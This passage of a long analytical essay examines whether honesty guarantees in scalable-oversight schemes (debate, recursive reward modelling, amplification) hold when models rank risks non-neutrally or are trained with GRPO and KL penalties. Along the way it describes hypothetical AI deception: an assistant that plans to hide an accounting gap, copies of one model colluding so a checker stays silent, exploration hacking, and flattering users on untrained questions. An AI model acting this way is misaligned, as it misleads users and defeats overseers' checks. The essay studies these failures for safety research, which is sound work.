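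Kim and Lee prove that a strategy profile is an equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier fully accepts its correct solutions and rejects every wrong one. The payoffs are averages over problems, but the proof needs only dominance, because no step trades a gain on one problem against a loss on another. A perfect verifier gets the best possible score on every problem. If the translator is unfaithful, or the verifier would accept some false solution, the translator can gain on one problem without losing on any other. If the verifier is imperfect and has to state probabilities, its loss function works as a scoring rule, and the result again depends on risk neutrality.

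The method also requires known answers for training, so it doesn't solve the problem of overseeing answers nobody can check. The translator answered 56.9% of the 1,024 test problems correctly, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a model trained with the ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

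## Recursive reward: honesty passed up a chain of assistants

Kim and Lee could train their verifier because they already knew the right answers. Recursive reward schemes are for tasks where nobody knows them. A debate judge relies on an opponent to expose a lie, but the judge in a recursive scheme relies on assistants trained on easier tasks, so those assistants have to be honest too.

### Two ways to build the chain

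Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling* in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In ordinary reward modelling, a user rates an agent's results, a separate model learns to predict her ratings, and the agent trains on the predictions. The recursive version repeats this with harder and harder tasks:

1. The user trains agent A₁ on a task whose results she can judge alone.
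2. A₁ helps her judge the results of a harder task, and her ratings train A₂.
3. A₂ helps her judge a still harder task, and so on.

One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take the user too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants in the same way.

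*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced a closely related method called *iterated amplification*. A person splits a question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of a model X, and combines the replies. X then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant in the next round.

The experiments tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the problem, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks this way.

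### The argument by induction

Leike and colleagues suggest that one could argue for the alignment of the whole chain in a way similar to mathematical induction. To prove a statement about all natural numbers by induction, mathematicians prove it for 1, then show that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next.

This is an informal argument, not a theorem like those for debate. It defines no game or payoffs and gives no bound on the error rate. Leike and colleagues state it in one sentence, so the premises below are a reconstruction of what the argument would need to assume to establish honesty.

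1. *Base.* The user can judge A₁'s work alone, so honest work earns A₁ the most reward.
2. *Help.* If an assistant helps honestly, the user can judge the next agent's work correctly.
3. *Motive.* Each agent cares only about the reward for its own task.
4. *Ranking.* Each agent chooses as it would if its own step were the whole game.
5. *Errors.* Small mistakes at one level do not grow at the next.

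If A₁ is honest, the second premise implies that honesty gives A₂ the highest reward, and the third and fourth imply that A₂ chooses it. The same reasoning then applies to A₃. As in debate, training also has to find the option that each agent ranks highest.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a shorter argument for iterated amplification, which is that the stronger AI is aligned because everything it does originates in human supervision. The argument does not explain why each assistant would pass that supervision on faithfully.

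The second premise is hard to satisfy even if every assistant is honest. Leike and colleagues point out that the user has to assess every aspect of the result, because training may push the agent in an undesirable direction on any aspect she leaves out. For example, if nobody checks the novel for plagiarism, the agent may learn to copy.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks, and people answered the subtasks it was unsure about. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points in reading comprehension and 10 in fact-finding, but did not raise it on three tests of spotting deception. They suggest that the subtasks asked about the topic of a conversation, not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The sample was small, with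 191 questions across eight datasets.

### When the plan and the step disagree

Neither of the 2018 papers discusses the fourth premise. Suppose an assistant checks a company's accounts for the user and earns nothing unless she needs its report, which happens only 25% of the time. If she does need it, the assistant earns 3 for an honest report that discloses a gap in the records. It earns 4 for a false report that hides the gap if she believes it, which happens 80% of the time, and nothing if she doesn't.

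The assistant values a chance of a reward by multiplying the reward by a decision weight. The weights are 0.6 for an 80% chance, 0.29 for 25% and 0.26 for 20%, close to what Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people in 1992.

| How the assistant evaluates its report | Honest | False | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its own step | 3 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | Honest |
| Over the whole chain, multiplying out the chances | 0.29 × 3 = 0.87 | 0.26 × 4 = 1.04 | False |
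| Over the whole chain, stage by stage | 0.29 × 3 = 0.87 | 0.29 × 2.4 = 0.70 | Honest |

Once the user has asked for the report, the assistant prefers the sure 3 from being honest. Before it knows whether she will ask, it compares a 25% chance of 3 with a 20% chance of 4, and plans to lie. Someone who tested the assistant on its own would find it honest and, using the induction, wrongly conclude that the chain is honest too.

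A risk-neutral assistant would lie either way, because the false report earns 3.2 on average. A designer might therefore raise the honest reward to 3.3. This would make a risk-neutral assistant honest both at the step and in its plan, but the assistant in the table would still plan to lie, since 0.29 × 3.3 is only about 0.96. The honest reward would have to be above 3.58 for that assistant to plan to be honest.

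The assistant in the last row first works out what the false report is worth at the step, then uses that value in its plan. It satisfies compound independence, so its plan always matches its choice at the step. The fourth premise therefore requires compound independence, which means full independence if the assistant also satisfies reduction. If the only outcomes are a fixed prize and nothing, the two-prize result applies, and reduction and stochastic dominance are enough.

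### Agents that keep to a plan

The procedure in the last row is *backward induction*. The agent finds the best choice at the last decision, replaces that decision with the value of the choice, and moves back one step at a time. In the argument for recursive reward, we also work out one agent's choice before considering the next, but we move up the chain instead of back from the end.

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it carries out its plans. Some economists used conflicts like the one above to argue that violating independence is irrational, because the agent makes plans that it will later abandon. Machina (1989) replied in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* that these economists were assuming *consequentialism*, which means that the agent ignores past risks at each decision. An agent can instead take those risks into account and keep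 to its plan.

In his best-known example, a mother has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either child. When one child wins the toss, she hands over the treat and does not toss again, although her options look the same as before.

Lotito's review, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, distinguishes four kinds of agent. They would behave differently in the accounts example:

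- An expected-utility maximiser makes the same choice in its plan and at the step.
- An agent that violates independence and ignores past risks plans to lie, but is honest when the user asks for the report.
- A sophisticated agent has the same preferences, but foresees by backward induction that it will be honest, and plans accordingly.
- Machina's agent plans to lie and does so, because it still counts the 75% chance that nobody would ask.

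Only Machina's agent breaks the fourth premise. An overseer therefore cannot treat dynamic consistency as a sign of honesty.

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, present a theorem of Peter Hammond's that limits the alternatives to expected utility. It concerns an agent that ranks plans by the final probabilities of their outcomes, respects stochastic dominance, and never reverses a strict preference because of a tiny change in those probabilities. If such an agent is also dynamically consistent and consequentialist, it must maximise expected utility. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) shows that when the order of events itself matters to rank-dependent agents, they can be both dynamically consistent and consequentialist, but only if they depart from expected utility in at most one stage, and a chain of five assistants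 has many more stages than one.

Machina's agent becomes more predictable at steps it rarely reaches. Border and Segal (1994) prove in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* that if the agent's preferences are smooth, they come very close to expected utility after an unlikely event. But the agent may still like risk and lie for that reason. The theorem also doesn't cover Tversky and Kahneman's formula for probability weights, which is infinitely steep at zero.

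### Training one level or the whole chain

The choice the assistant faces depends on how the developer trains the chain. If each level trains separately, every training run starts at the assistant's own step, so it learns from a choice between a certain reward of 3 and an 80% chance of 4. If the levels train together and the developer scores complete runs, the assistant gets no reward in three quarters of the runs, whatever it writes, so it learns from a choice between a 25% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4.

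An assistant that ranks these lotteries as in the table would learn honesty from separate training, but joint training would teach it to lie if it multiplies out the chances and keeps to its plan. A risk-neutral assistant would make the same choice under either kind of training, because the 25% chance multiplies both average rewards by the same factor.

Leike and colleagues find separate training conceptually clearer, but think joint training may be more practical because it exposes each agent to the right tasks. They add that the agents may share parameters or even be copies of one model. A single policy would then make the choices at every level, so a ranking of complete runs would shape them all.

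Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments because X learned by imitation and received no reward. But they expect many important applications to turn the combined answers into a reward for X to maximise, which would bring the problem back.

### Helpers with their own interests

Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model are easier to coordinate than people, because each copy trains only on the problem it is given and has no politics or conflicting preferences. Their claim is less certain when an agent's reward depends on other agents. Suppose a checker receives a reward of 1 for reporting an error, and the agent it checks receives 5 if its work passes. A checker that maximises only its own reward will report the error, but if the two are copies of one model that maximises their total reward, the checker will not report it.

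Even a checker that cares only about its own reward may stop checking. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to inspect them. The solver gains *g* by cheating but loses *L* if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns *c* for catching it, pays *a* for each audit, and loses a further *f* if the answer was honest. If *g* is positive but smaller than *L*, and *a* is positive but smaller than *c*, the only equilibrium is

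chance of an honest answer = (*c* − *a*)/(*c* + *f*), chance of an audit = *g*/*L*.

With *g* = 1, *L* = 4, *c* = 4 and *a* = *f* = 1, the solver is honest 60% of the time and the auditor checks 25% of answers. Doubling the penalty *L* to 8 halves the auditing rate, but honesty stays at 60%. Raising the auditor's reward *c* to 9 increases honesty to 80%. The solver cannot always be honest in equilibrium, because the auditor would then have no reason to check.

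This weakens the second premise of the induction, because how carefully an assistant checks depends on how often it expects to find something. Agarwal and colleagues also show that a solver and an auditor that gradually adapt to each other may not settle at the equilibrium, so they propose changing the rewards during training.

The experiment used programming problems and two copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the solver, wrote code or declined to, and the other, the auditor, could write a test to expose a bug. The two trained in turn, while a program chose among eight sets of rewards based on recent results. The share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%, but it stayed at about 60% when the rewards were fixed.

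On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver submitted wrong code 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. But it also declined more often and solved fewer problems. The evidence is preliminary because Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once. They also used test suites to check answers, and a recursive scheme would have no such tests for its hardest tasks.

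### Errors along the chain

If each of five levels works 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five work only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Branching makes this much worse. If every answer depends on three answers from the level below, five levels contain 121 answers, and the chance that all are right is about 0.2%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this, with slightly lower accuracy at each added depth, because a deeper question requires several correct answers from the level below.

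More levels can still help if they make each step easier. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calculates this trade-off using Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable model but has to oversee one that is 400 points more capable. She succeeds half the time in a single step. With one model in between, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the overall rate falls to 52%.

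Engels and colleagues then had language models play four oversight games, and estimated the best achievable success rate for a 400-point gap in general ability. It was 9.4% in a game where an AI tries to escape from its developer, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, and 51.7% for debate, where a judge who guessed would get 50%. These estimates assume that the steps are independent, and they note that dependence between steps could increase or reduce errors.

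A developer can also correct errors at every level. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into the smallest possible steps, which creates more places to fail but lets each step be corrected separately. For example, if each level is right 95% of the time, taking the majority of three independent answers raises that to 99.3%, and raises the reliability of a five-level chain from 77% to 96%. Voting helps much less if the answers tend to be wrong together, so the paper's method also discards outputs that show signs of shared errors.

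Shared errors are a particular danger when an AI helps the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, the majority answer of three people was right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. On questions that Google's Gemini got wrong, the majority's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when Gemini split the questions into subtasks.

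Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% and 64.5% with it, because people did better on questions the models got right. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the help. In one set of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

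## What the training algorithm maximises

Ruth, the debater that squares probabilities and the assistant that plans to lie each defeat a guarantee because of how they rank uncertain rewards. A defender of the guarantees can reply that a language model in training produces answers rather than choosing between lotteries, and the training algorithm makes some of those answers more likely. On this view, only the algorithm has to satisfy the axioms, and an algorithm that maximises average reward does so automatically.

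### Why averaging would be enough

The simplest such algorithm is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. It draws an answer from the model, observes the reward, and makes that answer more likely by an amount proportional to the reward. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, this procedure maximises the chance of a right answer, averaged over the training questions.

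In the invented protocol, a truthful answer always receives a reward of 0.6, while a false one has an even chance of receiving 1 or 0. If the model gives each answer a thousand times, the truthful answers total 600 and the false ones about 500, so training moves the model towards truthful answers. Someone who liked risk enough would choose the false answer, but the training calculation includes no preference for risk.

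Such an algorithm is risk neutral, as scoring rules and prover-estimator debate require. It therefore also satisfies reduction, independence and dominance. This fits the literal reading that Bergemann and colleagues list, in which a model's preferences are whatever training has reinforced.

The defence could succeed even if the finished model made strange choices when offered bets. But it depends on the factual claim that the algorithms in use maximise average reward.

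### GRPO and the arcsine

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, call group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the de facto standard for training language models to reason. It works like this:

1. Sample a group of answers to one question, for example eight.
2. Score each answer.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each score, and divide the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.
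4. Make answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely, in proportion to its size.

Because answers are compared within a group, the developer doesn't have to train a second model to predict rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the results of step 3 for right-or-wrong rewards. If the model gets a question right with probability *p*, a right answer counts √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and a wrong one −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At a success rate of 10%, a right answer counts 3 and a wrong one −1/3, while at 90% they count 1/3 and −3.

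Subtracting the average does not change what the algorithm maximises, but dividing by the standard deviation does. In the idealised case of very large groups, the division multiplies each question's update by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is the derivative of 2 arcsin √*p*. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the quantity that GRPO maximises is therefore the average over questions of

(2/π) arcsin √*p*.

Davis and Recht derive this function and say they are not sure why it would be a good choice. They also show that rejection sampling, which discards wrong answers and trains on the right ones, maximises something close to the logarithm of *p*. *CurveRL* (2026) notes that several newer methods also maximise a transformed success rate.

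A guarantee that holds on every question still holds after the change. If honesty gives the highest chance of reward on every question, it also gives the highest value of any increasing function of that chance. Guarantees about averages may not hold, because the function changes how much a gain on one question counts against a loss on another. The table compares two models on two questions. Model A gets the first question right 100% of the time and the second 10% of the time, while model B gets them right 60% and 55% of the time.

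| Method | Value of each question | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | *p* | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| GRPO | (2/π) arcsin √*p* | 1.205 | 1.096 |
| Rejection sampling | about log *p* | −2.30 | −1.11 |

GRPO favours A, although B is right more often. The function it maximises is steep near 0 and 1, so gaining the last few points of certainty on an easy question raises it more than an equal gain in the middle of the range.

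Davis and Recht don't discuss the axioms, but the example shows that GRPO violates reduction. Drawing a question and then an answer is a two-stage lottery with two prizes, and reduction requires that only the overall chance of success counts, which is 55% for A and 57.5% for B. GRPO instead values each question separately and averages the values. It still satisfies compound independence, since an improvement on any question raises the total. But reaching GRPO's maximum doesn't guarantee nearly the best average payoff, which theorems like the one for prover-estimator debate assume.

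How much this matters depends on whether improving on one question makes the model worse on another. Davis and Recht point out that a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would do so under any increasing function. Ge and colleagues interpret the division as a way of adjusting the step size while still maximising average reward. They prove that it speeds up training if updates for different questions don't interfere with each other. In that case, a gain on one question doesn't reduce the reward on another, and the example above cannot arise.

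Their experiments on mathematics problems support the assumption early in training, but interference grew later. Dividing by the standard deviation improved results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter one. So on right-or-wrong questions like these, the defence may be nearly right about the outcome even though it is wrong about the objective.

### Forecasts and shared luck

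The division does much more damage when all the answers in a group depend on the same chance event. This happens whenever a model trains on forecasts, because one outcome determines the score of every forecast in the group.

Suppose an event has a 75% chance of happening, and half of the model's forecasts are 75% and half are 100%. Under the quadratic rule, the honest forecast of 75% scores higher on average, because it scores 6.25 points lower than 100% when the event happens but 43.75 points higher when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these two gaps the same size, so the higher-scoring forecasts count 1 and the lower-scoring ones −1 in either case. Since 100% scores higher three times out of four, training moves the model towards it.

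GRPO makes the same mistake as an agent that picks whichever of two dice bets is more likely to pay more. When the outcomes of two options depend on the same random draw, GRPO can therefore favour even a stochastically dominated option.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this overconfidence in practice. They rewarded models with the logarithmic score, which is proper, and compared four training methods. The first test used a toy model and 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. In the second, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, and they scored its predictions against laboratory results. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

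| Method | What it does to each reward | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Subtracts the group average, divides by the standard deviation | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | Subtracts the group average | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | Subtracts the average of the other answers | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | Subtracts a learned prediction of the reward | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

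In the simulation, GRPO drove every forecast to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores does little harm when forecasts are spread evenly. Once forecasts gather on one side of 50%, however, scores vary much more when the unexpected outcome occurs, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence and forecasts move further toward the extremes. Accuracy hardly differed between methods, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

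The other three methods are the best evidence for the defence. Their updates at least approximately follow average reward, and the models learned to state nearly the right probabilities, regardless of any risk preferences they may have had.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. With large groups, GRPO trains the model towards a distorted target, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the example above, the standard deviations are 3.125 and 21.875, so the target is about 95% instead of 75%. With other standard deviations, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on prediction market questions, with and without dividing by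 the standard deviation. Under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule, the division made forecasts steadily worse by either score, mostly by exaggerating them, and left accuracy about the same.

Even without the division, different proper scoring rules can produce different training results. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using five proper rules. On 965 new questions, calibration error was 0.043 after training with the logarithmic rule and 0.057 with the quadratic rule. It was 0.095 with a rule that distinguishes mainly between forecasts near 50%, not far below the untrained model's 0.110. All five rules give the honest forecast the highest average score, but they penalise other forecasts by different amounts, which affects what a model learns in 200 training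 steps. The comparison is preliminary because three of the rules had only one training run.

A model may also make calibrated forecasts while reasoning poorly. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a model based on the one outcome that happened can teach it to rationalise that outcome.

### The price of leaving the reference model

Many developers also subtract a penalty when the model strays from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty helps to preserve what the model already knows. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*, let π₀(*y*) be the reference model's probability, and let *r*(*y*) be the reward. Training then maximises

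average reward − β × average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where both averages are over the model's own answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence. The best policy is a softmax, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential function of the reward:

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β).

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula for answers that earn 1 or 0. If the reference model is honest with probability *A*, and only honest answers earn the reward, the best policy is honest with probability

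*A*e^(1/β) / (1 − *A* + *A*e^(1/β)).

With *A* at 10% and β at 1, so that the reward gap equals the penalty coefficient, the optimal rate of honesty is about 23%. Beyond that point, more honesty increases the penalty by more than it increases the reward. Copying the reference model scores 0.10, and being honest 23% of the time scores 0.16. Complete honesty receives the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 2.30, for a score of −1.30. To make 90% honesty optimal, the developer would have to reduce β to about 0.23.

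The usual formula does not quite describe GRPO. Mroueh shows that the division changes the optimum, because it enlarges the reward gap relative to the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the penalty, as GRPO originally computed it, in effect averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's, and that the optimum is then not a softmax. For the same reference model and β at 1, the share of honest answers at the optimum is:

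| | Usual penalty | GRPO's original penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 23% | 32% |
| Reward divided by its standard deviation | 45% | 59% |

In all four cases, the model can be expected to keep lying at least 41% of the time, even though honesty always earns more. A result in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) extends this to games. If each player has a KL penalty and a reference model that gives every strategy a positive probability, every strategy also has a positive probability in equilibrium. This includes dominated strategies, so proving that honesty is dominant does not show that the trained model will always be honest.

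The penalised objective also violates independence, because it ranks 23% honesty above both complete honesty and complete dishonesty. An agent that satisfies independence never strictly prefers a mixture to both of its parts.

With a weak penalty and a large reward gap, the problem almost disappears. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default β of 0.04 in a widely used software library. With that β, the usual penalty and a reward gap of 1, the best policy lies less than once in a billion answers. But if honesty earns only 0.04 more than lying, the best policy is again honest 23% of the time. If it earns 1/256 more, as in the example of prover-estimator debate, honesty rises only from 10% to about 11%.

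Some developers drop the penalty, as Turtel and colleagues did to keep the scoring rule's incentives intact. This removes the pull towards the original model's behaviour, but the objective then ranks all policies with the same average reward equally. Dymetman points out that infinitely many policies maximise the average of a right-or-wrong reward, from those that give every right answer some of the time to those that always repeat one. In practice, training often reduces variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the average-reward objective itself, which a KL penalty only counteracts. A weak penalty may not be enough. In Dymetman's experiment with a very simple model, nine of 27 possible sequences were right, and with β at 0.1 the trained model produced one of them 97% of the time.

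Losing variety is harmless if one good answer is enough, but it is a problem for a debater who has to be unpredictable, like Bob in Li and colleagues' protocol.

### Answers never tried, questions never asked

Even an algorithm with the right objective learns only from answers that the model gives. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates how often a group contains both right and wrong answers. With eight answers per group and a success rate of 5%, about 34% of groups contain both. By the same formula, the share is about 8% at a success rate of 1%, and less than 1% at a success rate of 0.1%.

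Giving rare successes more weight helps only up to a point. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an objective based on the logarithm multiplies a question's update by 1/*p*, where *p* is the success rate. At a success rate of 10%, the multiplier is 10, compared with about 3.3 for GRPO. *RL2ML* (2026) treats the best weight as an open question when samples and training time are limited. But no weight helps if the model never produces the right answer. Davis and Recht conclude that training cannot make progress if neither the model nor its developers can produce correct answers.

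A KL penalty also limits training, because the softmax only multiplies the probabilities that the reference model already assigns. *SAGE* (2026) describes the result as stable training with limited exploration. With β at 0.23, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 80. This raises honesty from 10% to 90%, but an honest argument that the reference model gives once in a million attempts would still appear only about once in 12,000.

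These figures assume that the model samples its answers without regard to how they will affect its training. Exploration hacking breaks this assumption because the model deliberately avoids some answers. If those include the honest ones, the algorithm may satisfy every axiom without ever comparing honest answers with the alternatives.

The objective also averages over only the training questions. Suppose one model is honest everywhere, and another is honest on every kind of question used in training but tells users what they want to hear on other kinds. Both earn the same average reward and the same arcsine total, so neither objective favours the honest model. A KL penalty calculated on the training questions doesn't distinguish them either.

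A model can apply what it learns in training to new questions. Ye and colleagues' best forecaster, trained without the division, also improved on a separate set of forecasting questions, where its error fell from 0.612 to 0.528. But those questions were also about current events, and the model answered them by searching the same kind of news archive. Continuing to train a model during use, as in Buhl and colleagues' safety case, would add new questions to the average, provided someone can judge the answers.

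The same limit applies to how a model ranks lotteries. An algorithm that averages rewards over its training questions can teach the model to state accurate probabilities on those questions without determining how it will choose when a user describes a gamble of a kind absent from training.

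## How trained models choose between lotteries

Researchers can study such choices directly by describing two gambles to a trained model and asking which it prefers. The money is almost always imaginary. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, a choice between $20 and $30. The model wrote at length about whether it should be indifferent, since it cannot receive money, before picking the $30.

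If we read a model's preferences metaphorically, as a ranking that describes its choices well, its answers still count as evidence. But a ranking of hypothetical sums of money supports an honesty guarantee only if it also describes how the model plays the oversight game.

### Reasoning models and expected value

Tak and colleagues tested four axioms that together imply expected utility:

- *Completeness.* The model chose between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then chose again with the order swapped. It failed if its choice changed or it would not compare them.
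- *Transitivity.* The model compared three options in pairs and failed if its choices formed a cycle.
- *Continuity.* The model chose between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. It lost marks for switching more than once.
- *Independence.* The model compared two lotteries, then compared them again after the experimenters had mixed each with the same third lottery.

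Models complied more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Without it, they often failed even the basic requirements.

The independence test is a weak test of independence. In the published example, one option pays $30 with a 67% chance and $10 otherwise, and the other pays $20 with a 67% chance and $10 otherwise. The first option dominates the second, so Ruth would pass even though she violates independence. The prompt also told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so the test partly measures how well the model does arithmetic and follows instructions. Holt's two questions, on which Ruth's preference reverses, would be a harder test.

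Older studies disagree on whether models satisfy the independence axiom. *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making* (2023) found ChatGPT's answers roughly consistent with the axiom in a few questions about winning watches, eggs and computers. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* tested GPT-3.5 on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices much like the $3,000 example, and found that it violated the axiom in the opposite direction from people.

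When the prompt set no goal, reasoning models mostly maximised expected value. Tak and colleagues had models choose between sure amounts from $10 to $100 and gambles whose average payoff was 5% to 15% higher or lower than the sure amount. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble when the gamble's average payoff passed the sure amount. Without reasoning, models' choices often barely responded to the difference. This suggests that a trained model can be close to risk neutral, though the model they studied most closely has only 4 billion parameters.

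Larger models may behave differently from smaller ones. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran classic experiments from psychology and economics on several model families and found that answers to preference questions became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models and found two clusters, one of reasoning models and one of conversational models. Whether a model reasons may therefore matter more than its size.

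A few words in the prompt can also shift a model away from risk neutrality. When Tak and colleagues told models to act mildly frightened, the models never gambled. When told to act angry, Qwen3-4B sometimes gambled even when the sure amount was higher than the gamble's average payoff. Compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so a "frightened" model may still rank lotteries consistently, but without the risk neutrality that a scoring rule assumes.

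Most models also nearly always chose known odds over unknown ones. They were offered a prize for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from an urn with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions. This could matter for debate, because the two-prize result does not cover an aversion to unknown odds. But the choices are weak evidence of such an aversion, because a model would choose the same way if it considered the urns equally good and always broke the tie in favour of the known one, or if it suspected that the unknown urn held fewer red balls. To rule out these explanations, the experimenters would have to offer bets on black as well, and add a small bonus for choosing the unknown urn.

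### Dominance, and the letter on the option

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. After averaging over the two orders of presentation, Buchanan and Foster found that when one investment had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation, every model favoured it every time.

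They call this respect for stochastic dominance, but that is a different property. Suppose returns follow a bell curve. An investment with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 10% almost never returns more than 50%. One with an expected return of 11% and a standard deviation of 30% returns more than 50% about a tenth of the time. Neither stochastically dominates the other, and a gambler could reasonably prefer the second.

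*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* gives better evidence on dominance. This forum post reports a preregistered experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. In eight of its pairs of gambles, one gamble dominated the other. The models chose a gamble from each pair and also priced both. On these eight pairs their choices and prices seldom disagreed, so they probably recognised the better gamble in most cases.

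Labels had a large effect in Buchanan and Foster's experiment. When options A and B were the same investment, nine of the 12 models put, on average, more than 95% of the probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the options are identical. It may be harmful in an oversight game, where honesty can score only slightly more than lying (1/256 of a point in the prover-estimator debate example). A habit of picking the first option could then decide whether the model is honest.

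Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the original two also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries.

All 12 models were risk averse, but to very different degrees. By the formula Buchanan and Foster fitted, an investment with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% is worth a sure gain of 7.1% to the least cautious model and a sure loss of 1.4% to the most cautious. Tak and colleagues' model was nearly risk neutral, and the difference may be due to reasoning. It may also be due to the prompt, since written advice about annual portfolios usually recommends caution.

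### One ranking or several

The four-model experiment mainly tested for preference reversal. In each of its 28 main pairs, one gamble offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. In separate conversations, the models chose between the two and stated a selling price for each.

The models' choices conflicted with their own prices 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. In these conflicts, the model usually chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, as people do. Random variation explains only part of this, because at the highest settings at least 27.1% of choices would conflict with the prices however the answers were paired. Karni and Safra's explanation cannot apply, because it depends on the random offer that turns a price into a payment, and these models only named prices.

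Inconsistency of this sort might still be noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in pairs on each of four topics: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives.

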